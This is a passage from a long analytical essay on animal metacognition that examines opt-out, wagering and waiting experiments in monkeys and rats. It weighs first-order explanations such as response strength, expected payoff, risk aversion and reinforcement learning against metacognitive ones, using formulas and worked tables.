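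The evidence seems weaker than that, because an animal can carry a learned habit into a situation where the habit no longer helps. In a further analysis, Ferrigno and colleagues found that the monkeys were more accurate with drawings that had more detail or looked less like the rest of the set. The monkeys therefore had reason to learn to bet on striking pictures, and a black drawing is more striking than a pale grey one. The habit should fade with enough practice, but a small effect loses the monkey few tokens and gives it little reason to change.

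In the same analysis, the monkeys bet higher on the detailed and unusual drawings even among correct trials alone. Ferrigno and colleagues take this to mean that the bets depended on how the drawings looked, and not only on accuracy. But some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a monkey remembers 80% of the detailed drawings and guesses among four options on the rest, about 6% of its correct answers are guesses. If it remembers only half of the plain drawings, that share rises to 20%. A monkey that bet purely on the strength of its memory would therefore bet higher on the detailed drawings even among correct trials. The contrast result doesn't have this problem, because contrast made no difference to accuracy.

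A judgement can be based on how something looks and still be about memory, so the illusion doesn't favour the first-order view. The monkeys were partly betting on how a drawing looked, but people in the font experiment also went by how the words looked when they answered a question about their own memory. The monkey experiment does count against the idea that monkeys always read off the strength of a memory directly, but people don't always do that either.

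### Monkeys that always bet the same way

Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, looked for a similar illusion in 17 capuchins and 5 rhesus macaques. "Fluency" here means how easily an animal takes in a stimulus. A monkey saw a picture for one second and, after a ten-second delay, had to find it among four pictures. It bet before the test, at either the start or the end of the delay. A high bet brought four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second timeout for a wrong one. A low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout.

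Four capuchins failed the training. The other monkeys did 2,000 trials in each of three phases, apart from a few that dropped out or fell slightly short. In the second phase, the pictures were either large or small. Eleven of the sixteen monkeys bet high on at least 90% of trials, and three bet low on at least 90%. In the third phase, Beran and Friedlein added a set of red pointed shapes that were hard to tell apart. The monkeys kept betting as before, even though they were right on 76% of the trials with ordinary clip art and only 28% of those with the shapes, barely better than guessing.

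Beran and Friedlein conclude that monkeys do not flexibly bet on how well they will remember something, at least in this type of task. Their reward scheme makes this hard to judge. In the token task, a monkey that bets low gets a token even if it is wrong. In Beran and Friedlein's task, a wrong answer earns no pellets under either bet, and a right answer earns twice as many under the high bet as under the low one. A high bet therefore earns more pellets per trial at any accuracy above zero, and the only reason to bet low is to save time.

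How much that matters depends on how long a trial takes. Suppose a trial without a timeout takes 15 seconds, including four seconds for the monkey to start the trial, bet and answer. The table applies both sets of payoffs to the accuracies from the third phase, in which about 70% of trials had clip art.

| Strategy | Token payoffs: tokens per trial | Pellet payoffs: pellets per minute |
|---|---|---|
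| Always bet high | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Always bet low | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Bet high on clip art, low on shapes | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Bet high only when right | 2.2 | 7.9 |

Betting by the type of picture would have earned these monkeys about 11% more pellets per minute than always betting high. With tokens, the same strategy would have beaten the best fixed bet by about 39%. So the monkeys had a small reason to bet low on the red shapes, but only if they tracked pellets per minute rather than per trial. Most of them always bet high, which was a good strategy and required no thought.

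But payoffs can't be the whole explanation. The monkeys that always bet low were giving up a lot of food. Beran and Friedlein also note that monkeys in their laboratory had bet successfully under this design in 2005. In the first phase, before the extreme habits set in, accuracy did not differ significantly between high and low bets, which is probably the best evidence in the paper that the monkeys weren't basing their bets on their memories.

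Beran and Friedlein favor the explanation that betting while remembering a picture was too demanding for the monkeys. In the first phase, accuracy was indeed slightly higher when only one bet was available and the monkey had nothing to decide. But this difference disappeared in the later phases, and they call the evidence ambiguous. They also acknowledge that the monkeys may have noticed the contrast between two and four pellets more than anything else about the task.

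The study provides little evidence about the illusion itself, because a monkey that bets high on 98% of trials with small pictures has almost no room to bet higher on large ones. Only a capuchin called Nala still varied its bets much in the third phase, and its bets depended on timing. Nala bet high on fewer than half of the trials when it had to bet at once and on nearly all of them after the delay, although the monkeys as a group were about equally accurate in both conditions.

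### How long a rat will wait

Rats can bet on an answer by spending time waiting for the reward. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort smells and delayed the reward, so that a rat could either wait for it or give up and start a new trial. The rats were more willing to wait when their confidence, as estimated from a model of their decisions, was higher. Lak and colleagues turned this choice into a continuous measure.

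Lak and colleagues gave ten rats mixtures of two odours, in proportions from 80:20 to 50:50. The rat went to the left or right port, depending on which odour it took to be stronger, and kept its snout there. If it was right, a drop of water came after a delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and it eventually left. The researchers withheld the water on 10% to 15% of the correct trials because otherwise they could not have measured how long a rat would wait after a right answer.

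They define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence. In signal detection terms, x is now the rat's noisy reading of the mixture, in percent of the first odour, and the decision boundary b is at 50. If all mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the true one lies somewhere on a bell curve centred on x, whose standard deviation σ is that of the noise. The choice is correct if the true mixture is on the same side of the boundary as x, so confidence is the share of the curve on that side:

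C = ½ [1 + erf(|x − b| / (σ√2))],

where erf, the error function, is a standard way of writing areas under a bell curve. With σ = 10, a reading of 50 gives a confidence of 50%, a reading of 55 gives 69%, 60 gives 84% and 70 gives 98%. The only thing that changes from trial to trial is the distance between the reading and the boundary, so a brain that has the reading already has what it needs to compute confidence.

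The rat could learn from practice how often water follows a reading of 60. It would not have to represent its own unreliability to do this, even though the noise σ is a property of the rat rather than the smell.

Lak and colleagues then worked out how long a rat should wait. A rat that has waited for some time without getting water should become less confident, because water would probably have come by then if the choice had been right. The delays followed an exponential distribution with a time constant τ of 1.5 seconds. Leaving aside the first half second, a rat that starts out 80% confident should be only about 35% confident after three dry seconds. It should leave when the water it can expect per second falls below κ, the rate it could earn by starting new trials. The best waiting time is then

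W = τ ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − κτ) / κτ) ].

If a rat can earn a drop every 7.5 seconds elsewhere, κτ is 0.2. The rat should then wait about 2.1 seconds when its confidence is 50%, 2.7 seconds when it is 60% and 5.4 seconds when it is 90%.

The rats' behaviour agreed with the model in several ways. When they waited longer, they were more often right, even with the same mixture, and accuracy rose from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest. The easier the mixture, the longer they waited after correct choices and the less time they waited after wrong ones.

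This last pattern follows from the distance rule. A rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes its reading all the way across the boundary, and the reading seldom lands far beyond it. If the true mixture is two standard deviations from the boundary, readings on the wrong side are on average only 0.37 standard deviations past it. With a 50:50 mixture, the average distance is 0.80. A rat that had only learned how long to wait after each smell would have waited equally long whether it was right or wrong, so the waiting times must depend on the rat's reading on that trial, which an observer cannot see.

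*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) reports similar behavior in four macaques, which showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward in a memory task and a perceptual one. The researchers calculated how well each monkey's waiting time separated its right answers from its wrong ones, adjusting for how good it was at the task. All four monkeys scored above zero on both tasks.

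Kepecs and colleagues also recorded from single neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Many fired as the confidence model predicted, and learned links between smells and outcomes could not readily explain the pattern. The researchers concluded that a brain can compute confidence with relatively simple operations and that doing so may be a basic part of all decision-making. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, later found neurons there that encoded confidence in choices about sounds as well as smells, and whose activity predicted how long a rat would wait. They regard this kind of abstraction as a requirement for metacognition. It may well be one, but it isn't enough, because the chance of getting water can also depend on either a smell or a sound, which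 makes it just as abstract.

To test whether rats need this region for their bets, Lak and colleagues silenced it in four rats with the drug muscimol. The rats sorted the smells as well as before and waited about as long on average, but how long they waited depended much less on whether they were right. They waited less after correct choices and longer after wrong ones, whereas a general loss of interest in water would have shortened both waits. The drug had no effect in three other rats in which it had missed the region to one side.

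Four rats is a small sample, but the result shows that a rat can lose the ability to use confidence while keeping the ability to choose. Lak and colleagues describe the orbitofrontal cortex's role as "second-order and metacognitive", but the lost ability may have been first-order. They think the brain probably computes confidence together with the choice, in perceptual areas, and passes it to the orbitofrontal cortex, which uses it to predict outcomes. If so, the rats lost the ability to adjust their expectation of water to how clear the smell had been, and an expectation of water is a first-order state. The equation for waiting time fits this reading, because confidence enters it only as the probability that water will come.

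## Explaining opt-outs by stimulus strength and expected reward

A rat waiting for water needs its confidence only to predict whether the water will come. Two models explain opt-outs in a similar way. In each model, the animal responds to how a stimulus seems and to the reward each response tends to bring. It meets both standard criteria without representing its own mind.

J. David Smith, whose group had tested the dolphin Natua, published one of these models with three colleagues in 2008. Foote and Crystal accepted that it could explain their results with rats. In *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Crystal (2019) recalls that they had planned to test whether the rats would transfer the behaviour to new tasks, and that models of this kind undermined the prospect of finding metacognition.

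### Competing response strengths

Foote and Crystal's rats earned six pellets for correctly judging a noise as short or long, and three for declining the test. In the response-strength model, as Crystal and Foote describe it, each of the three responses (short, long and decline) has a strength, and the rat makes the strongest one.

The easiest noises, which lasted 2 and 8 seconds, act as anchors. The tendency to answer "short" is strongest when a noise sounds 2 seconds long, and it fades as the noise sounds longer. The tendency to answer "long" fades in the same way from 8 seconds down. The formula for both is

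strength = e^(−s × d),

where d is the distance between the anchor and how long the noise sounded, and s sets how quickly the tendency fades. Declining earns three pellets whatever the noise was, so its strength is the same for every noise.

Smith and colleagues measured distance in steps of 2%, which puts the anchors 70 steps apart. They fitted the model to an idealised version of the rats' results and got 0.098 for s and 0.110 for the strength of declining. Suppose a noise sounds 2.5 seconds long, about 11 steps from the short anchor. "Short" then has a strength of 0.33, well above that of declining, so the rat answers "short". If the noise sounds 3.8 seconds long, "short" has a strength of 0.04 and "long" 0.03, so the rat declines. If it can't decline, it answers "short". With these values, the rat declines every noise that sounds between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds long.

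The chosen-forced advantage follows because the same noise can seem longer on some trials than on others. Suppose a 3.6-second noise sounds like 3 seconds half the time and like 4.4 seconds the other half. A rat that has to answer will be right half the time. If it can decline, it will do so whenever the noise sounds like 4.4 seconds and answer "short" whenever it sounds like 3. It will then be right on every test it takes, without having to know that it sometimes mishears noises.

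Crystal and Foote point out that the response-strength model differs from the explanation that earlier experiments had tried to exclude, in which an animal learns to decline after particular stimuli. In the model, the animal does not learn when to decline. It has a weak, constant tendency to decline because declining has been rewarded in the past, and it does so only when its tendency to give each of the two answers is even weaker. Showing that an animal has not learned which stimuli to avoid therefore does not exclude the model.

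The model is a mathematical version of response competition, but it fits the rats' procedure a little awkwardly because a rat chose whether to take the test before the levers came out. The competition would have to involve levers it could not yet press. It seems more natural to suppose that the rat had learned how much food to expect from taking the test after a similar noise.

### The expected payoff of each response

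Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, start from expected food. They call their model the behavioural economic model. Applied to the rats, it has five steps:

1. A noise lasting t seconds produces an internal reading x. Over many presentations, the readings form a bell curve with its centre at ln t and a standard deviation of σ. The logarithm reflects the fact that animals judge durations by their ratio.
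2. Each reading makes it more or less likely that the noise was short. By Bayes' theorem, P(short | x) = P(short) × P(x | short) / P(x).
3. The expected payoff of answering "short" is Q(x) = P(short | x) × A, where A is the reward for a right answer. The payoff of answering "long" has the same form, and declining always pays the same amount.
4. The rat makes the response with the highest expected payoff.
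5. To predict how often the rat will decline a noise of t seconds, one adds up the probabilities of all the readings at which declining pays most: P(decline | t) = ∫ p(decline | x) P(x | t) dx. Here p(decline | x) is 1 at those readings and 0 at all others.

Jozefowiez and colleagues stress that the rat's decision involves no uncertainty, because a given reading always leads to the same response. Responses vary only because the readings vary.

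In this form the model wrongly predicts that the rats will never decline, because with these rewards even a guess earns as much on average as declining. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. Many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a variable amount with the same average, which makes sense if each extra pellet is worth less to them than the one before. The model represents this by replacing A with A^c. The animal is indifferent to risk if c is 1, avoids risk if c is below 1, and seeks risk if c is above 1.

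The value of c that best fitted the rats was 0.46. At that value, six pellets are worth 2.28 units and three are worth 1.66, so doubling the food makes it only 38% more valuable. The rat declines when

P(correct) × 6^c < 3^c, or P(correct) < (3/6)^c.

With c = 1 the cut-off is 50%, which the better answer never falls below. With c = 0.46 it is 73%.

Someone who thinks that the rats know when they don't know has to assume risk aversion too. Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that a rat that knew it was guessing would otherwise have no reason to prefer declining. They add that if a right answer wins 100 dollars and a wrong one costs nothing, a person who knows they don't know the answer should still guess unless declining pays something.

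Adding risk aversion is therefore reasonable, but Jozefowiez and colleagues chose the value of c to match how often the rats declined, without measuring the rats' attitude to risk separately. With c = 0.46, a rat should be indifferent between a 50% chance of six pellets and a certain reward of about 1.3 pellets. An experimenter could offer rats this choice with no noise to judge, and if they were much less cautious than predicted, that would cast doubt on the explanation. Carruthers also explains opt-outs by how an animal appraises risk.

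### How well the model fits the rats

Jozefowiez and colleagues first chose σ to match the rats' accuracy on forced trials, which gave 0.38, and then chose c. They show their predictions as curves, so the numbers below are a new calculation from their fitted values, with all eight durations equally common.

| Duration of the noise | Declined | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen | Advantage |
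|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.62 or 4.42 seconds (hardest) | 47% | 60% | 66% | 5.5 points |
| 2.97 or 5.38 seconds | 37% | 78% | 88% | 9.6 points |
| 2.44 or 6.56 seconds | 23% | 90% | 97% | 6.3 points |
| 2 or 8 seconds (easiest) | 11% | 97% | 99% | 2.7 points |

With these values, the rat declines any noise that sounds between 3.12 and 5.12 seconds long, almost exactly the same range as in the response-strength model. A 4.42-second noise seems to fall in this range 47% of the time. It sounds longer 35% of the time, so the rat correctly answers "long", and shorter 18% of the time, so the rat wrongly answers "short". The rat is therefore right on 66% of the tests it chooses to take (35 out of 53), compared with 60% if it had to answer every time.

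So the model declines hard tests more often than easy ones, and at every duration it is more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. It doesn't quite satisfy Crystal and Foote's stricter version of the second criterion, which requires this advantage to keep growing as the test gets harder. The advantage grows at first but shrinks on the hardest noises, because even those that sound clearly short or long are quite often the opposite.

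The rats did not behave exactly as the model predicts. They declined the shortest and longest noises more often, and they were more accurate on chosen tests only for the hardest noises. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that the model paradoxically shows "rather better 'metacognition' than the rats". They consider the misfit irrelevant to their main point, that an animal without metacognition could pass the standard tests. They are right, but the misfit does matter for explaining how the rats actually made their choices.

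The averages also hide large differences between the rats. *Metacognition in the Rat* (Falkovich, 2022), a critical post with the same title as Foote and Crystal's paper, gives figures for all eight rats. Five never declined a test. The other three declined about 15%, 45% and 70% of hard tests, and 0%, 20% and 40% of easy ones.

In the behavioural economic model, such differences could come from c. For each of the three rats, the next table gives the value of c that would match its opt-outs on hard tests, assuming that all three heard equally well (σ = 0.38). It also shows what that value implies for the easiest noises and for a simple gamble.

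| Declined, hard tests | Value of c needed | Declined, easy tests: model | Declined, easy tests: rat | Certain reward worth as much as a 50% chance of six pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.81 | 3% | 0% | 2.5 pellets |
| 45% | 0.48 | 11% | 20% | 1.4 pellets |
| 70% | 0.26 | 22% | 40% | 0.4 pellets |

Under this explanation, the rat that declined most would have to accept less than half a pellet in place of an even chance of six, which is hard to believe. Even that preference would account for only about half of its opt-outs on easy tests. The rat probably had some other reason to decline, such as a habit of going to that hole. Declining at random would also help explain why the rats gained so little accuracy by choosing their tests, since random opt-outs remove easy and hard trials alike.

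The five rats that never declined are easier to explain, because any rat with c at or above 1 should always take the test. They could have been as able as the other rats to hear the noises and to tell good readings from bad ones, but their choices would not have shown it. They may also never have learned what the second hole was for.

### Memories that fade

Crystal and Foote extend the response-strength model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing distance from an anchor with the fading of a memory trace. The tendency to take the test weakens as the trace fades, and the monkey declines once that tendency is weaker than its constant tendency to decline. Traces must also vary in strength from trial to trial, or the monkey would be no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay.

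They explain Hampton's control trials in a similar way. When the monkey saw no sample, its latest trace came from the previous trial and would have been very weak by then. On this view, the monkey declined the test for the same reason it would after an unusually long delay.

Jozefowiez and colleagues had more trouble with memory, and the reason is instructive. They treat forgetting as a growth in noise. After a delay D, the standard deviation of the remembered value is

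σ = σ₀ + kD,

where σ₀ is the noise with no delay and k is the rate at which it grows. They expected opt-outs to become more frequent as the delay got longer, as they did in Hampton's experiment. Instead, the model's opt-outs first increased and then decreased.

A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose there are two possible samples, which produce average readings of −1 and +1. Declining earns half as much as a right answer, and c is again 0.46. When the noise is 1, the animal does best by declining whenever the reading is between −0.49 and +0.49. The table compares an animal that uses this range after every delay with one that has learned the best range for each delay.

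| Noise, growing with delay | Correct when forced | Declined, same range for every delay | Declined, range depends on delay | Correct when chosen, range depends on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 15% | 3% | 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 24% | 24% | 91% |
| 2 | 69% | 17% | 61% | 82% |
| 4 | 60% | 9% | 94% | 76% |

As the noise grows, more of the readings land far from zero. An animal that ignores the delay treats a reading of +3 as strong evidence, even when its memory has become so noisy that the reading is weak evidence. It therefore takes most of the tests on which it is close to guessing.

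Jozefowiez and colleagues solve the problem by assuming that the animal takes the length of the delay into account. The same reading then has a lower expected reward after a long delay than after a short one, so the animal declines over a wider range of readings. Opt-outs rise with the delay, and the chosen-forced advantage also grows, from about 1 percentage point to 16 in the example.

One might object that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the new delays, too few to learn a separate range for each. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that the monkeys had already practised extensively with two delays and could have generalised from those. They also note that one of the two monkeys was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, which suggests that it was relying on the delay alone and had therefore learned about the delays quickly enough.

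They explain the pigeons' results in the same way. In some studies, pigeons declined tests more often after longer delays without becoming more accurate on the tests they took. A bird that responds only to the length of the delay would do the same. This is a better explanation than saying that pigeons lack metacognition, because it also accounts for the increase in declined tests. But it does not show that the monkey whose accuracy did improve lacked metacognition, since a strong memory could have affected its choice in more than one way.

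### Rats that ask to hear the noise again

In *PLAY IT AGAIN* (2010), Foote tried to find a result that the response-strength model could not produce. A rat heard a noise and then had to take the test at once, had to hear the noise again first, or could choose between the two. Hearing it again earned one pellet, and a right answer afterwards earned six more.

Rats were expected to judge hard noises less accurately after choosing to hear them again than after being made to. If a rat knows when it is in a poor state to judge a noise, it will ask for a repeat at those times, whereas forced repeats will come at good and bad times alike. Seven rats completed the experiment, and their accuracy on hard noises was about five percentage points lower after chosen repeats than after forced ones.

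Foote then simulated the response-strength model with more than 280,000 combinations of settings. In the combination that best fit the rats' results overall, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Foote concluded that the rats had shown metacognition.

The conclusion seems too strong, because the result depends on how a rat uses two hearings of the same noise. The best-fitting settings gave all the weight to one hearing, apparently the second. If the first hearing has no effect on the answer, choosing a repeat because of how the noise first sounded hardly affects accuracy. But a rat that averages the two hearings would ask for a repeat when the first is close to the middle. The first hearing would then pull the average towards the middle and make a mistake more likely. With σ = 0.38 and repeats on two thirds of the hardest noises, such a rat would be about three percentage points less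 accurate after chosen repeats than after forced ones, even if it had no representation of its own state.

The simulations included settings that averaged the hearings, but those fitted the results worse overall. So Foote's experiment counts against this version of the model. It is weaker evidence against first-order explanations in general, which could combine the two hearings differently. The rats also asked to hear easy noises again on 64% of trials and hard ones on 67%. The difference was not statistically significant, so they showed little sign of asking for repeats because a noise was hard. The extra pellet gave them a reason to ask for a repeat of either kind of noise.

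### What the probability is about

The behavioural economic model includes a probability, P(short | x), so one could argue that it still attributes uncertainty to the animal, though not by name.

The animal doesn't need to represent this probability separately, though. Jozefowiez and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to calculate the expected reward for each response, but a rat could learn it from experience. If answering "long" after a noise that seems about this long has brought food six times out of ten, the rat only needs to learn how much food to expect on average, a single value that combines the probability and size of the reward.

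An experimenter could test this by suddenly changing the reward for a right answer from six pellets to twelve. A rat that had stored only the average payoffs would have to learn new ones for every kind of noise, while a rat that separately estimated its chances of being right could adjust after encountering the new reward once. Foote and Crystal kept the rewards the same, so their results fit both explanations.

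Even a separate estimate would not have to be about the rat, since P(short | x) is about the noise.

The noise σ is a better candidate for information about the animal itself, because it measures how reliable the animal's own perception or memory is. In the rat task σ never changes, so a rat can behave correctly without keeping track of it. In the memory task σ grows with the delay, and the animal has to treat the same reading differently as its memory gets worse. The delay is a public cue to how bad the memory has become, so the animal can learn how much reward to expect from each combination of reading and delay. But suppose its memory or attention became less reliable for reasons no observer could see, and it declined more readings at exactly those times. The models above could explain this only by giving the animal a private signal of its own reliability. Even then, the animal might not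 represent that signal as being about itself.

Crystal and Foote distinguish primary representations, which are about a stimulus, from secondary representations, which operate on primary ones. They grant that a memory trace is internal, but so are all representations, and an ordinary memory test also requires a memory trace. An animal with a second kind of response doesn't necessarily need a second kind of representation, because the same trace can determine both whether it takes the test and which picture it chooses.

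For these reasons, they think researchers should accept the simpler explanation until some result rules it out. They add that a single clear case of metacognition would change how they interpret the older experiments. If an animal needed metacognition to pass one test, it would no longer be simpler to assume that it passed the others without metacognition.

This rule is sensible for deciding what an experiment has established, but less useful for deciding what is true. The equations would work equally well for a person who consciously felt unsure about every noise between 3.1 and 5.1 seconds and declined for that reason. Jozefowiez and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they suggest that their model might explain some human results too and wonder whether the concept of metacognition is useful even for people. But we know that people sometimes think about their own uncertainty, so a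 model that fits well without metacognition can't show that metacognition is absent.

Their main complaint is that nobody has proposed a rival model that includes metacognition. In their view, the word "metacognition" names an ability without explaining how it works. If their own model failed, they would not count that as evidence for metacognition, because another simple model might succeed. They would accept as evidence only a model with metacognition that explained the results better. Crystal agrees that the field needs such a model, with every stage of processing spelled out, to compare with existing ones such as Le Pelley's, which is based on associative learning.

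One could add a step to the behavioural economic model in which a reading near the boundary produces a state that represents the animal as unsure, and that state leads it to decline. If this step always worked perfectly, the new model would make the same predictions as the old one. To be useful, the step would have to do something more, such as introduce its own errors or work immediately in an unfamiliar task. Jozefowiez and colleagues admit that their model, which relies on generalisation between similar stimuli, may have difficulty explaining why the monkeys' betting carried over from perceptual tasks to a memory test.

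### Bias and sensitivity

An animal may opt out often because it is cautious or because it recognises its bad trials, and a model should distinguish these causes. In the behavioural economic model, c determines how cautious the animal is, and σ limits how well it can tell good trials from bad ones. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, treats caution and this ability as separate traits and asks when natural selection would favour each.

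Watson simulated a population of individuals that each made 100 decisions in a lifetime. Opting out always earned 1. Attempting the task earned a reward R for success and nothing for failure. The true chance of success, P, changed from one decision to the next. An individual estimated it as

estimate = P + error + B,

where the error came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 − M. It attempted the task if its estimate multiplied by R was greater than 1. The bias B made an individual more or less willing to attempt any task, whatever its chances. The trait M, which Watson calls metacognition, made its estimates more accurate but carried a cost. Individuals that had earned more, after paying this cost, left more offspring, which inherited their traits with small random changes.

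High values of M evolved in environments where the chance of success varied a great deal. They also evolved where the task was usually hard but the reward was large, even when M was very costly.

For example, suppose that success earns 4, opting out earns 1, and the chance of success is zero half of the time and 50% the other half. An individual that always attempts the task earns an average of 1 per decision, the same as one that always opts out. An individual that can tell the two situations apart averages 1.5. Over 100 decisions it gains an extra 50, while the largest deduction for perfect accuracy in Watson's simulations was 20. If the chance of success were always 25%, there would be no difference to detect, so accuracy would bring no gain to offset the deduction.

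When the chance of success varied little, individuals instead evolved a bias towards attempting tasks that were usually worth it and declining those that were not. Where tasks were easy and well rewarded, bias and accuracy were nearly interchangeable, and individuals with very different values of M earned about the same. Watson suggests this might explain why capuchins show signs of metacognition in some experiments but often fail opt-out tests.

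Bias may also be the only difference between the five of Foote and Crystal's rats that never declined the test and the three that did. The overall number of opt-outs is therefore a poor measure of an animal's ability to monitor uncertainty. The difference in opt-outs between hard and easy trials is a better measure, but a strong bias can hide that difference, because an animal that always takes the test never opts out of either kind.

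Watson's model does not show whether that ability involves metarepresentation. Watson sets that dispute aside and assumes that opt-out tests can measure metacognition. In the simulations, the chance of success depends only on the task and is the same for everyone, so an individual that estimates it accurately has learned how hard the task is but nothing about itself. Watson also expects much the same results if individuals estimated the size of the reward instead of their chance of success. The ability to judge how much fruit is on a branch would then evolve under much the same conditions as the ability to judge whether the branch is within reach.

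## Attempts to rule out learned cues and reward history

An animal can pass the standard opt-out tests by learning how much food each kind of stimulus tends to bring. To test whether monkeys do only this, researchers have removed what this learning depends on by no longer rewarding opt-outs, delaying feedback until the end of a block of trials, and moving monkeys to unfamiliar tasks.

### Four kinds of explanation

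In 2009 Hampton listed the kinds of cue that could lead an animal to opt out, and how an experimenter might exclude each:

- Environmental cues. The animal learns that something outside it goes with failure, such as a middling tone, a long delay or a noise in the room. If so, it should do badly when the stimuli change.
- Behavioural cues. The animal learns that its own slowness or wavering goes with failure. If it has to choose before the test appears, it has nothing to waver over yet.
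- Response competition. No answer attracts the animal strongly, so it opts out by default. Offering the opt-out before or after the test, instead of during it, prevents this.
- Introspection. The animal responds to a private state, such as a weak memory. Hampton thinks researchers can probably reach this conclusion only by excluding the others.

Hampton then applied the list to seven sets of studies. All four explanations could account for Natua's behaviour. The monkeys that bet tokens had taken longer to answer when they were wrong and when they went on to bet small, so they could have used their own response speed to choose their bets. Hampton's 2001 memory experiment was the only one in which every explanation except introspection was either excluded or unlikely.

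Baker, the monkey that judged whether a picture had been in a list, declined most often when the picture had not been in the list, even though it was usually right about those pictures. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on those trials. If it was, it may have been declining because of its slowness rather than its chance of being right.

An animal's own behaviour is hard to classify as either a public or a private cue. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an observer can see an animal waver, but the animal also feels its own movements. Such behaviour contributes to people's reports of confidence too, so using it as a cue doesn't set an animal apart from people.

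A bigger problem is that Hampton's category of introspection includes private signals that might not involve any representation of the animal's own mind. Hampton sketches three ways a monkey could assess its memory. It could detect that a memory is present without knowing what the memory is of, call up an image of the sample and go by how vivid it is, or try to recall the occasion when it saw the sample. A monkey that goes by vividness uses a signal no observer can see, but it could treat the vivid image as information about what was on the screen, as in Carruthers's rule, without representing it as a memory.

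### Opt-outs that earn nothing

Foote and Crystal's rats and Hampton's monkeys got food for opting out, which could make that response attractive in its own right. In *The comparative study of metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to confirm that rewarding the response makes associative explanations harder to rule out.

Smith and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which two rhesus monkeys judged whether arrays had more or fewer dots than a central value. No array had exactly that number of dots, and the central value varied between sessions from three to seven. The monkeys could opt out of a trial, but this brought only the next randomly chosen trial. They made the most errors, and opted out most often, on the numbers nearest the central value.

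The opt-out symbol brought these monkeys no food, so they can't have chosen it for a direct food reward. They could still gain by opting out, because it saved them from timeouts. Suppose a monkey gets all the easy trials and half of the hard ones right, and sees equal numbers of each. A trial takes 3 seconds, and an error adds a 20-second timeout. The monkey earns about 5.6 rewards a minute if it answers every trial, 10 if it skips the hard trials, and about 4.1 if it skips half of all trials at random.

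Smith and colleagues stress that opting out speeds up an animal's rewards only if it does so selectively, so the animal must have some way to detect difficulty or the risk of error. They are right, but within a session the hard trials were always those with numbers next to the central value, so a monkey could skip them by learning which numbers often led to timeouts.

Smith and colleagues also offer evidence from six capuchins. In one version of a sparse-dense task, the capuchins could earn food by giving a third answer, "middle", to boxes of intermediate density. In another, they could opt out of the same boxes. They easily learned to answer "middle" but hardly ever opted out. The experimenters then removed the easiest trials and lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds, so that one error took up as much time as about 30 correct trials. Five of the six still hardly opted out.

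Smith and colleagues argue that if opting out were just another learned response to intermediate boxes, the capuchins would have learned it as easily as "middle". But "middle" earned food immediately, while opting out only avoided a possible timeout, so associative learning could well be quick for the first response and slow for the second. The capuchins' failure to opt out is therefore weak evidence that monkeys that do opt out use something other than association.

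### Feedback at the end of a block

If an animal gets a timeout right after misjudging a difficult stimulus, it can learn to avoid that stimulus. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues tried to prevent this by deferring feedback. Two monkeys did a sparse-dense task in blocks. At the end of each block, they received all the rewards they had earned and then all the timeouts. Because the outcomes no longer followed the order of the trials, the monkeys couldn't tell which answer had led to which outcome.

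One of the two monkeys still opted out adaptively. The task had 26 levels of density, and "sparse" was the right answer for levels 1 to 13. This monkey set its boundary too low, at about level 9, where it was equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense". When it answered, it was right 95% of the time at level 6 but only 24% at level 13, yet it opted out equally often at both.

This monkey opted out most often near its own boundary and less often on either side, much as Natua had. If it had learned to avoid stimuli with a poor record of reward, it should have opted out far more at level 13. This is good evidence, though from only one animal, that the monkey wasn't simply avoiding whatever had brought it timeouts.

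In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues tested people and monkeys using both deferred feedback and a change of task. As Smith and colleagues describe it, a monkey trained on sparse and dense boxes might later have to judge whether lines were short or long, or whether ellipses were round or flat. In some of these tasks, the density of lit pixels no longer indicated the correct answer. The monkeys still opted out of the hardest trials.

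### Learning from the easy trials

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that a simple reinforcement learning model can account for the main results of the Couchman experiment and several other findings that researchers had thought such models could not explain. In these models, the animal tracks from trial to trial how rewarding each response to each stimulus has been.

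The feedback restriction applied to the hardest trials, so an animal could still learn this way from easier trials and generalise to those without immediate feedback. In the 2006 experiment, for example, the monkey briefly got immediate feedback on the easiest stimuli when it moved to a new range of densities.

A simplified example, separate from Le Pelley's own simulations, shows how this can work. Suppose a monkey practises only on levels 1 and 26. Each time it answers correctly, it updates the value V of that answer by the rule

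V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward, here 1, and α is the learning rate, here 0.1. Starting from zero, V reaches 0.88 after 20 rewarded answers. The learning spreads to similar stimuli but weakens with distance, so that a stimulus d levels away has a value of

V × e^(−d/5).

Finally, suppose that opting out has a constant value of 0.1, which the monkey learned in earlier tasks where skipping a trial led to other trials that often brought food.

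| Density level | Value of "sparse" | Value of "dense" | Value of opting out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Sparse |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Sparse |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Sparse |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Opt out |
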